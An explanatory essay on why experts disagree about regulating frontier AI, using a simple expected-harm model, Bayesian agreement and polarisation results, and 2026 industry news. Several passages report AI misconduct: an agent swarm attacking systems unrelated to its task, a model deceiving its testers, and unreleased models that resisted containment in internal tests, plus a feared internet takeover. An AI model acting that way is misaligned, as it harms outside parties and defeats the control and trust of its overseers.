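# Why experts with shared evidence disagree about regulating AI risk

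## What are experts on AI regulation disagreeing about?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through laws and binding standards for the people who build and use it. Much of the current debate is about whether developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, should have to pass tests, admit inspectors or slow down before they build stronger systems. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia rejected it. Zuckerberg thought companies already had reason to be careful, and Huang thought market forces made new laws unnecessary.

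Executives have businesses to protect, but scholars also disagree about regulating AI, even with access to the same studies, data and arguments, which they may weigh differently. *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), by the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, reports that experts disagree about which risks should come first, whether and when those risks will arise, and who should be responsible for dealing with them. Only the second question plainly calls for a forecast. A view on a rule combines several judgements, so people can agree on most of them and still take opposite sides.

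### Five terms in one judgement

A simple condition separates the judgements. A person supports a rule when

w × p × e × H > C

Here p is the probability of the harm without the rule, and e is the share of that probability the rule removes. H is the size of the harm, and C is the cost of the rule in the same units. The weight a person places on avoiding harm relative to cost is w, so someone with a w of 10 would accept up to ten units of cost to avoid one expected unit of harm.

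Suppose four people consider the same proposal, and the harm is a hundred times as large as the cost of the rule, so H = 100 and C = 1.

| Person | p | e | w | w × p × e × H | View of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | supports |
| Ben | 0.5% | 0.3 | 1 | 0.15 | opposes |
| Chloe | 10% | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | opposes |
| Dev | 0.5% | 0.3 | 10 | 1.5 | supports |

Ana supports the rule and Ben opposes it because she thinks the harm is twenty times as likely as he does. Most people imagine this kind of dispute when they hear that experts disagree about AI. Chloe shares Ana's estimate of the danger but opposes the rule because she expects it to remove only a twentieth of the risk. Dev agrees with Ben about the odds but supports the rule because Dev cares ten times as much about avoiding the harm. Anyone who guessed the four experts' positions from their estimates of the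 danger alone would be wrong about Chloe and Dev.

Dividing both sides by w, e and H gives the probability at which each person would switch, C / (w × e × H). It is about 3.3% for Ana and Ben, 20% for Chloe, and about 0.33% for Dev. So evidence that moved everyone's p to 5% would lead Ben to support the rule but would not change Chloe's position. Her crux, the question whose answer would change her view of the rule, is whether it would work.

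Many people share Chloe's doubts. Andrew Lensen, a lecturer in AI at Victoria University of Wellington, would love to see a global agreement to slow development but finds it hard to imagine in the current geopolitical climate. In *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026), Lensen contrasted the treaty that saved the ozone layer, where a clear alternative existed and action was cheaper, with the missed target of the Paris climate agreement. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks such a deal could be harder to reach than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. These remarks concern e, which depends on both how much safer everyone would be if all parties complied and how likely they are to comply. Unlike Chloe, Lensen still wants New Zealand to push for an agreement. Pushing for one is less of a burden than complying with it, so even a small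 e may be enough to justify the attempt.

A person's e can also change over time. In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that safety researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His p has also risen, because AI now helps to build its successors. He still opposes a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anyone who finds that worry decisive will give a national pause an e of zero, or a negative e if they think the pause would add to the danger.

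### Which terms are matters of fact

Of the five terms, p and e are empirical because they depend on whether the harm will occur and how much of it the rule would prevent. Research could in principle lead Ana and Ben to agree, even if nobody yet knows how. The term w is evaluative, so no experiment would show Dev that 10 is the wrong weight.

H and C depend on both facts and value judgments. How many people a cyberattack would hurt is a factual question, and so is how much a company would spend on complying with a rule, or how many years a slowdown would add to the search for a cure. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so on his view a delay could lead to many more deaths. But deciding which harms and costs to count, and how to compare a lost life with a lost job, requires value judgments. Existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or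 a collapse from which civilisation does not recover, is the most extreme case. Someone who counts only people now alive and someone who also counts all the generations that would never exist can agree on every fact about the event and still give values of H that differ by many orders of magnitude.

Research communities, as well as individuals, disagree about which AI harms regulation should cover. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examine the tension between AI safety, which has concentrated on severe accidents and loss of control, and AI ethics, which has concentrated on harms such as discrimination by systems already in use. They distinguish four ways of handling this tension, from open confrontation to deliberate bridging. The two fields disagree partly about how likely different harms are and partly about which harms regulators should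 address first. Better forecasts would not settle the disagreement about priorities.

Professional risk managers make a similar distinction. In the traditional practice that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes, analysts express risk as the likelihood and severity of harm, and an organisation decides separately how much risk it will accept and on what basis. The paper also identifies a less obvious choice, the baseline. Many AI organisations now measure marginal risk, the difference a system makes compared with a baseline, but they choose different baselines. If a chatbot helps a would-be poisoner no more than a search engine does, it adds no risk compared with the search engine, but it may add considerable risk compared with a world that has neither. Two people who report different values of p may therefore be using different baselines.

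### How sure is sure enough

The condition takes p as given, but p comes from research, and researchers must decide along the way what to believe. Those decisions depend on a standard of proof, which is how much evidence of danger, or of safety, a person requires before acting. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic argument that no one can set that standard on scientific grounds alone. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide when it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. People rightly demand much more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how high a probability the scientists of the Manhattan Project had required for the hypothesis that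 the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever put the question to themselves in that form.

The obvious objection is that scientists need not accept any hypothesis, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to others. Rudner answered that to report a probability of p is already to accept the hypothesis that the probability is p. This is probably too quick, since a person can be 30% confident of something without having settled any further question about that confidence. The philosopher John Norton, in *Epistemic Virtues*, denies that Rudner's paper establishes the claim in its title. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to attack the argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which advisers have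 to communicate their results. That narrower claim is the one that matters for regulation, and it looks much easier to defend, since a minister rarely receives a full probability distribution and instead hears that a model is or is not dangerous.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applied the argument to laboratory research. Inductive risk, a term she takes from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. A test can give a false positive, where it detects an effect that is not there, or a false negative, where it misses one that is. For a given test, reducing one kind of error increases the other. In studies of toxic chemicals, false positives lead to too much regulation, which is costly for industry, and false negatives lead to too little, which harms public health. The balance researchers choose between these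 errors therefore has moral consequences, and Douglas finds that they face this choice at every stage of their work.

Her main example is a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree and resorted to majority votes. A pathologist who judges every doubtful growth harmless will miss some cancers, but judging them all malignant will raise some false alarms. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would help, but they could still recognise the rats given the two higher doses by other damage to the liver.

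Toxicologists also disagreed about what the study meant. At the lowest dose the rats had no significant excess of cancer, and some took this as a sign that small doses are safe. Others pointed out that with only 50 animals in each group, the study could not have detected a rise of one percentage point, which would mean many cancers among millions of people. Larger studies would have reduced both false positives and false negatives, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost roughly $3 million. Countries that assumed a safe threshold permitted about a hundred times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

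Douglas holds that values should affect only which mistake to risk when the evidence is uncertain, and that wanting a chemical to be safe is never evidence that it is. Her example does not prove that the pathologists' values affected their readings, since slides that are hard to read would produce scattered judgements even among people who cared only about reading them correctly. Rudner was sure that working scientists make value judgements, but he left it to the psychology and sociology of science to confirm this. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) answer Brian MacGillivray, who rejects the argument as it applies to risk assessment. They concede that his criticisms defeat some versions of it, but maintain that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

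Experts on AI risk have to extrapolate from the systems they have observed to more capable ones, much as toxicologists extrapolate from the high doses they test to the lower doses people encounter. In a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal. Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe, and fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. A sceptic can accept every detail of the incident and conclude that developers find such faults and fix them. Which reading an expert accepts depends on how they assume faults grow with capability. Experts also have a reason to favour one reading if they think underestimating the danger would be worse than overestimating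 it, or the reverse.

Experts arguing over AI policy often disagree about the standard of proof without saying so. Bommasani and his co-authors held in 2024 that risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policy, because major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard leads governments to neglect whole classes of risk, because some harms are hard to measure and others have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded, and that record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. They add that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. That history is a good reason to be suspicious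 of such calls, but it doesn't show that any particular one is wrong.

Casper and colleagues mainly want regulation that produces evidence, such as duties to document and disclose, and the camps have moved closer on this point. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that policy should help generate scientific evidence as well as follow it, and that expert disagreement can be a reason to speed up that work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise counts modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence, along with observed harms. A duty to disclose is less burdensome than a ban, so C in the condition is small, and even someone with Ben's forecast might accept it.

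### What the condition leaves out

A sum of costs and benefits does not account for rights. One person may hold that a company has no right to impose even a tiny chance of death on people who never agreed to it, and another that the state has no right to license the publication of software. Both object to deciding by adding up costs and benefits, not to the value of w.

The five terms also leave out fairness, because H and C are totals and don't show who bears them. Casper and colleagues observe that AI researchers tend to be people who gain from new technology. They add that ideas of fairness formed in Western debates about race and gender may miss much of what matters in India, which has a caste system, religious conflicts and 22 official languages. The terms also leave out who has the authority to decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial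 competition makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when Amodei's own company is winning the race. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing but said that a handful of companies must not control it. Someone who agrees with Ana on all five terms could still raise these objections to who holds the power.

The most serious obstacle to calculating expected harm is deep uncertainty, where people have no agreed basis for assigning probabilities. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI Snake Oil* that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, is not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate against. If they are right, we cannot multiply the probability of a catastrophe by its severity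 to get the expected harm. They conclude that policymakers should not act on speculative estimates, but declining to act is also a decision that needs some justification.

When the numbers are weak, conclusions depend heavily on the starting assumption. Most writers on AI risk assume that humanity will survive and ask what might go wrong. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead assume that powerful AI will destroy humanity and ask what might save it. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) takes up this approach. The two approaches should logically arrive at the same probability, but in practice they put the burden of proof on different people. Amodei objects to both if they treat disaster as a matter of chance, and argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who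 build and govern AI. The condition can account for that, since e measures what one such choice achieves, but it handles one rule at a time and is of little help with a long series of choices that affect one another.

### Who counts as an expert

No profession covers all five terms. AI researchers know most about what systems can do and how they fail, which bears on p and the technical side of e. Policy specialists know more about whether firms obey rules and whether agencies enforce them. Economists study costs, growth and jobs, so they know most about C and part of H. Forecasters are skilled at assigning probabilities to events in fields that are not their own. Some of them are superforecasters, generalists with a documented record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. None of these groups has special authority over w.

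Results from surveys of "experts" depend heavily on whom the organisers invite. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* collects judgements from more than 270 people, including risk practitioners in financial services, staff of the Korean and British AI safety institutes, and professors. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* draws on more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries and suggests that they are not concerned about it. The UCL team asked an open question, what worried people most about AI, so the answers show which concern came to mind first. A researcher who would put the chance of catastrophe at 5% might still have written about misinformation.

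No institution speaks for all these people either. Almost 100 experts contributed to an international scientific report on advanced AI, through a nomination process involving 30 countries. Yet in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, Bommasani and his co-authors still expected consensus to be difficult because of "striking divides in the AI community on core issues". *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) also notes that no single body can form expert consensus on AI. It sorts the people who submit evidence to American regulators into issue advocates, who narrow the choice towards a policy they favour, and honest brokers, who widen it. An expert who recommends one policy has already combined all five terms, including w, and a regulator who hears only the recommendation cannot tell which term produced it.

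## Can people who reason well draw different conclusions from the same evidence?

Of the five terms, p seems to be the one experts should agree on, because it is a matter of fact. When two people give different values for p from the same evidence, we may suspect that one of them has reasoned badly. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) formalizes this suspicion in a theorem, but the theorem holds only under strict conditions, which experts who argue about AI seldom meet.

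### Aumann's theorem

Aumann proved that if two people have the same priors, and their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. A prior is the probability a person gives an event before seeing new evidence. Two people have common knowledge of something when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

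Two people who reason well can reach the same conclusion by sharing only their probability estimates, even if they have seen different evidence. Suppose Eva and Finn both start at 50% that a new model is dangerous. Each privately runs a test that comes out positive for 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. Eva gets a positive result and moves to 80%, while Finn gets a negative result and moves to 20%. They tell each other only these numbers. Finn can work out that only a positive result would have taken Eva to 80%, and she can likewise work out his result. The two results cancel out, so both return to 50%. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage that Econlib quotes, call another person's opinion a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

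The general proof uses the same idea. Let M be everything that Eva and Finn commonly know. Eva may have any of several pieces of private evidence compatible with M, but her probability for the event must be the same in every case, or Finn could not be sure of it. The probability she would give the event if she knew only M is an average of these identical numbers, so it is the same number. The same is true of Finn. Because they have the same prior, they would give the event the same probability if they knew only M, so their actual probabilities are equal.

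If two people know that they disagree and continue to disagree, at least one assumption of Aumann's agreement theorem is false in their case. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider identical priors the most doubtful assumption. They add that obstacles to sharing data can also make it hard to turn honest estimates into common knowledge. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, examines four assumptions that the proof uses but the theorem doesn't state. One is that both people commonly know that each of them updates by the rules of probability, which fails if either suspects the other of wishful thinking.

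Doubts about honesty are a particular problem with AI. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that sceptics see AI companies' warnings about their own technology partly as a way to make their products seem all-powerful. Someone who believes this learns very little from a developer's estimate of a 10% chance of disaster.

Different priors matter less than people tend to expect. Under Bayes' rule, a person multiplies the odds they gave a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Ana's 10% chance of harm is odds of 1 to 9, and Ben's 0.5% is 1 to 199. Suppose both see evidence of danger with a likelihood ratio of ten. Ana moves to 53% and Ben to about 5%, and her odds remain 22 times his. But Ben's threshold for supporting the rule is 3.3%, so he now supports it. So does Chloe, who shares Ana's forecast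 and has a threshold of 20%. All four people now support the rule, although Ana thinks the harm is eleven times as likely as Ben does.

### One report, two readings

Ana and Ben moved in the same direction, but the same evidence can also move people in opposite directions. Suppose Eva and Finn both think there is a 50% chance that models of a certain kind are dangerous, and a laboratory then reports that its model deceived the people testing it. Eva thinks dangerous models would usually hide their deception, and that a laboratory that catches and publishes a case probably has its models under control, so the report lowers her estimate. Finn thinks deception is mainly a symptom of danger, so the report raises his.

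| | Probability of the report if dangerous | Probability of the report if safe | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 0.3 | 0.6 | 50% | 33% |
| Finn | 0.8 | 0.4 | 50% | 67% |

Eva's new figure is (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.15 / 0.45, or one third. The same calculation gives Finn 0.40 / 0.60, or two thirds. Both accept that the report is true, and neither has broken a rule of probability.

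This doesn't contradict Aumann's theorem, although Eva and Finn started with the same probability of danger. The theorem requires a common prior over everything they are uncertain about, including whether such a report would appear. Beforehand, Eva would have given the report a probability of 45% and Finn 60%.

More reports of the same kind would push Eva and Finn further apart. If a second report is independent of the first, Eva falls to 20% and Finn rises to 80%, and after five such reports they are at about 3% and 97%. They need evidence about how reliable the reports are. Researchers could build some models with known hidden faults, mix them with sound ones, and count how often a laboratory's testers report deception in each group. If the testers reported it in about 80% of the faulty models and 40% of the sound ones, Eva would have good reason to adopt Finn's reading.

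*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that two people with opposing views can rationally both grow more confident after seeing the same data, a pattern many psychologists had treated as plainly irrational. If the two agree about how probable the data are under each hypothesis, and differ only in their priors for the hypothesis, they must shift their beliefs in the same direction. They can shift in opposite directions if a third factor also affects the data and they hold different beliefs about it. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob see an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is ahead. Alice believes Smith is playing white and Bob believes Smith is playing black, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player and he concludes that Jones is.

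For Eva and Finn, the third factor is how well dangerous models hide from testers. Someone who thought their two readings equally likely to be right would give the report a probability of 0.55 if the models are dangerous and 0.5 if they are safe, and so would raise their probability of danger only from 50% to 52%.

The same explanation may fit a study that Plous published in 1991. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power read identical descriptions of a real breakdown that was safely contained. The supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and the opponents more certain that it was unsafe. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may expect breakdowns in any plant and judge a plant by whether it contains them, while opponents may think that a safe plant does not break down. The attack on Hugging Face can be read in the same two ways. But Jern and colleagues say only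 that their explanation of the study is possible, and Plous blamed bias in how people processed the information.

They also ran an experiment in which 417 people online diagnosed an invented patient. Participants saw a chart showing how common four diseases were, two in each of two classes, and judged which class the patient's disease belonged to. They then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, the first result indicated the most common disease in the class they already favoured, and the second indicated a rare disease in the other class. The chart gave them good reason to dismiss the second result as an error. In the paper's illustrative example, a doctor who starts out 65% sure of one class should become 82% sure of it, while a doctor with the mirror-image beliefs should become 82% sure of the other class.

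Some participants did reason this way. When the experimenters also asked them which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% grew more certain, compared with 22% in a control group whose results gave no reason to prefer either test. Without that question, the most common response was to grow less certain, which is a mistake in this task. Jern and colleagues call the results qualified support for their account. People can polarise for good reasons, but many participants did not follow the reasoning even when given the relevant numbers.

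### Why more data may not be enough

Eva and Finn might hope that they would agree if they saw enough data. A standard result is that two people will eventually agree, however far apart they began, if both give the truth some chance and know how the data relate to it. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) show in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that this result depends on people being completely sure what the data mean.

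Suppose Eva thinks the probability that AI models are dangerous is one third, Finn thinks it is two thirds, and they watch an endless series of safety tests together. Eva is almost sure that models will fail 70% of the tests if they are dangerous and 30% if they are safe. Finn is almost sure that the figures are 80% and 20%. Each leaves a tiny chance that the tests are uninformative. If the failure rate settles at 70%, Eva becomes nearly certain of danger, while Finn, who expected 80% or 20%, concludes that the tests are uninformative and returns to two thirds. If the rate settles at 80%, Finn becomes nearly certain of danger and Eva returns to one third. Whatever the rate turns out to be, they stay at least a third apart, and both know this in advance. Each expects to learn the truth and expects the other not to. Bringing their predictions closer together does not remove the gap, provided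 each is confident enough in the exact figure.

People often have good reason to distrust a signal because it is surprising. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site would be strong evidence, and residue at three sites would look like proof. If the inspectors found residue everywhere in the country, they would start to doubt their instruments.

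Whether a small doubt prevents agreement depends on the doubt's mathematical form. If the doubt about the failure rate follows a bell curve, which makes large surprises extremely improbable, the two people still come to agree. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that when the doubts are small, the two people's beliefs will be very close for a long time before they can separate again. Experts on AI have far from endless data, so this period matters more to them than what would happen in the limit. But people who disagree about which way a report points have a far larger doubt than the ones in the theorem. Further test results alone may not bring them to agreement.

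### Drift that people can predict

In all these models, people update by the standard rules, so the probability they hold today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after the next piece of evidence. Mathematicians call this the martingale property, and real people seem to lack it. Before the laboratory's report, Eva gives it a 45% chance of appearing, which would take her to 33%, and a 55% chance of not appearing, which would take her to 64%. The average, weighted by those chances, is 50%, her starting probability. She cannot know in advance that the evidence will leave her less worried, because then she would already be less worried.

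Yet people can often predict how their opinions will change. A graduate choosing between a job on a safety team and one selling chatbots can guess which would leave her more worried about AI in five years. The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that sorting into like-minded groups often makes people's beliefs change predictably, and that standard rational models cannot account for this. In *Rational Polarization*, he extends the criticism to the work of Jern and colleagues. Different background beliefs can explain why two people's opinions diverge, but not how one of them could predict the divergence.

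He concludes that the standard assumptions are too strict, and that predictable drift can be rational. His explanation relies on ambiguous evidence, meaning evidence that even a good reasoner cannot be sure how to interpret. Someone who finds a flaw in an argument knows it is flawed, but someone who searches and finds none cannot tell whether the argument is sound or they missed something. Each search makes the person more accurate on average. But if they search mostly through arguments they dislike, they will find most of the flaws there, and drift further towards the view they already held.

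A defender of the standard rules would reply that anyone who can see the drift coming should correct for it now. This is convincing when the cause of the drift has nothing to do with the truth. If the safety team would make the graduate more worried whatever the facts were, she should discount some of the worry. But on Dorst's account, each step also teaches her something, so discounting all of the worry would leave her less accurate. Another objection is that Dorst shows only that a rational person could drift in this way. Motivated reasoning, in which people believe what suits them, would produce much the same pattern, so the cause can't be identified from the drift alone.

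### Giving way to an equal

So far Eva and Finn have each ignored the other's disagreement. The philosophers Adam Elga and David Christensen think that a person who finds that an equally informed and competent judge disagrees should move substantially towards that judge's opinion. In Christensen's example, two friends work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. If both have been equally reliable in the past, neither has reason to favour their own answer. Thomas Kelly objects that this overlooks the original evidence. If one friend did the sum correctly, she has better grounds for her answer than the other has for his.

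If Eva and Finn split the difference between 33% and 67%, they return to 50%, as if the laboratory had published nothing. That seems sensible if neither understands such reports better than the other. If one of them does, they have ignored real evidence, which is Kelly's objection.

Elga himself saw that the advice has little force in messy disputes. People who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected questions too, so neither regards the other as an equally good judge. Similarly, AI experts who expect catastrophe and those who dismiss it often also disagree about how quickly models will improve, whether companies can be trusted, and what counts as a relevant precedent. Each side can therefore see the other's confidence as another sign of poor judgement.

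### How much of the evidence on AI do experts share?

People who reason well can also disagree because they have seen different evidence, as experts on AI have. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system called Model 2. The company used it heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described the debates inside the companies and said that the models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. An outsider who puts the danger at 0.5% and a developer who puts it at 10% may both be reasoning well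 from what they have seen.

But differences in access to the models don't fully explain the disagreement, because people with access disagree too. Mills found that some insiders think the control problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff also disagree about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

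The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, shows how much people who support the same request can disagree. Its signatories asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger thezvi collected their reasons in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Among the signatories at OpenAI, Dean Ball did not know whether or when a slowdown would be needed. Leo Gao thought the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to survive. Micah Carroll could imagine urgently wanting an indefinite ban, and a colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping.

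The letter was ambiguous enough for all of them to sign. thezvi thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and justified, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complains that it covers up a dispute between people who put the chance of destroying civilisation at 2–20% and people who put it above 90%. Either way, a signature reveals very little of what Aumann's theorem requires people to know about one another. The share of staff who signed is also hard to interpret. One rough count put it at 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind, but those who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never been asked.

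In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) also reports the response of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger agreed that AI could kill everyone, put the chance above 10% within the next decade, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but he was still working there. Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree that the risk is alarmingly high, and disagree about what a worried researcher should do.

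Coxon thinks Anthropic's staff stay in the race because they believe no rival would act as responsibly, so Anthropic has the best chance of building very powerful AI safely. If they are right, a safety researcher who leaves makes everyone less safe, but otherwise one who stays is helping to speed up the race. This is a disagreement about e, applied to a career instead of a law. Seeing an unreleased model does not settle it, because the answer depends on how competitors would behave and how much influence safety staff have over their employers.

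Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before Coxon's resignation became news, and went to the evaluation organisation METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face partly through luck. A colleague who credited the company's precautions could draw the opposite conclusion from the same record, much as Eva and Finn did with the laboratory's report.

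In October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, called on researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) also describes how he once played down colleagues' warnings. He says he could not face the possibility that his life's work would do harm, and believed what he needed to believe in order to continue. His colleagues had already given him the arguments, so missing information cannot fully explain why he resisted them. But he changed his mind after ChatGPT came out, which suggests that new evidence still mattered.

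The disagreements inside the companies make it unlikely that everyone would agree on policy if the unreleased models were open to all, but they are weaker evidence that access makes no difference. The insiders who spoke to Mills ranged from people who thought the problem could be fixed to people who wanted to stop training. That range is narrower than in the wider debate, where Zuckerberg and Huang saw no need for a slowdown. Access may have brought the insiders' forecasts closer together and left them disagreeing about remedies. Even within one company, employees don't all see the same evidence, because few of them test a model before its release. Mills's sources are anonymous, and the report does not give the number who held each view.

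Samuel Marks, who leads a model oversight team at Anthropic, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior employees may be more worried because they have seen more of the evidence. Or the most worried people may have joined first and risen furthest, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company that presents itself as the more safety-minded of the two. Comparing insiders with outsiders cannot separate these explanations. A better test would be to ask the same outsiders for their estimates of the risk before and after they work with an unreleased model.

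## Does group identity change how people judge the evidence on a risk?

Eva and Finn disagreed while both were trying to find out the truth. People may also disagree about a risk because they accept evidence more readily when its conclusion suits a group they belong to. The research on this comes almost entirely from surveys and experiments on the general public, mostly American and usually about climate change, nuclear power and guns.

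### From cultural theory to cultural cognition

The idea came from anthropology. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas (not the Douglas who wrote about dioxin) and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky asked why people worry about some dangers and ignore others. They argued that nobody can attend to every danger, so people select those they can blame on conduct their way of life already condemns. The Lele of what was then Zaire, for example, lived with fevers, tuberculosis and leprosy but worried most about lightning, barrenness and bronchitis, which they tended to blame on the misconduct of someone powerful. Mary Douglas and Wildavsky explained the American environmental movement in a similar way. They argued that members of close-knit egalitarian groups already distrusted large organisations, so they were ready to see pollution by those organisations as the great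 danger of the time.

Mary Douglas classified ways of life by how much rank and role restrict people and how strongly a group binds its members. Hierarchists have strict ranks within a strong group, while egalitarians have a strong group without ranks. Individualists have neither, and fatalists live under strict rules without belonging to a strong group. If this cultural theory of risk is right, a person's way of life should predict which hazards they fear.

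Around 1990 Wildavsky and Karl Dake turned the theory into survey questions, with a separate scale for each way of life. Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, found that such scales explained only about 5 to 10% of the variance in how dangerous people rated a hazard. He got much better predictions from people's attitudes to the particular technology, though an attitude to nuclear power is already close to an opinion about its dangers.

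Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues changed the measurement and added a psychological mechanism they call cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of one's group. They use two scales instead of four, one running from hierarchy to egalitarianism and the other from individualism to communitarianism. Respondents say how far they agree with a series of statements, and the researchers combine the answers into a score on each scale. Agreeing that society should dramatically reduce inequalities of wealth, race and sex moves a respondent towards the egalitarian end, and agreeing that government should limit people's choices for the good of society moves them towards the communitarian end. A "hierarchical individualist" is in the top half of the sample on both hierarchy and individualism, and an "egalitarian communitarian" is in the bottom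 half on both.

Kahan expected these two groups to disagree especially about environmental risks, because accepting that industry is dangerous gives governments a reason to restrict it. Hierarchical individualists dislike such restrictions, and egalitarian communitarians often welcome them. The statements measure something close to politics, and a person who wants government to limit individual choices will probably want it to limit factories too. So we can't learn much about how people handle evidence from a correlation between the scales and views on pollution alone.

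### Why being wrong can cost a person nothing

Kahan proposes a mechanism called identity-protective reasoning, in which people assess evidence so as to keep their standing in a group. He thinks the conditions for it are rare. Americans of every outlook agree that antibiotics work against bacteria, and on such questions people who understand more science generally form more accurate beliefs. But occasionally a factual claim becomes a sign of group membership, and people start to infer from someone's view of it which side that person is on.

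Once a belief is tied to group membership, a person can gain or lose from holding it in two ways. If the belief is false, they may act on it and suffer, or help to bring about a bad policy. If their group rejects the belief, they may lose friends, trust or work. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, imagine an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who admits to being anxious about climate change, and an English professor in Boston who tells her colleagues that the scientific consensus is a hoax. Both might be shunned, and neither can change the climate alone.

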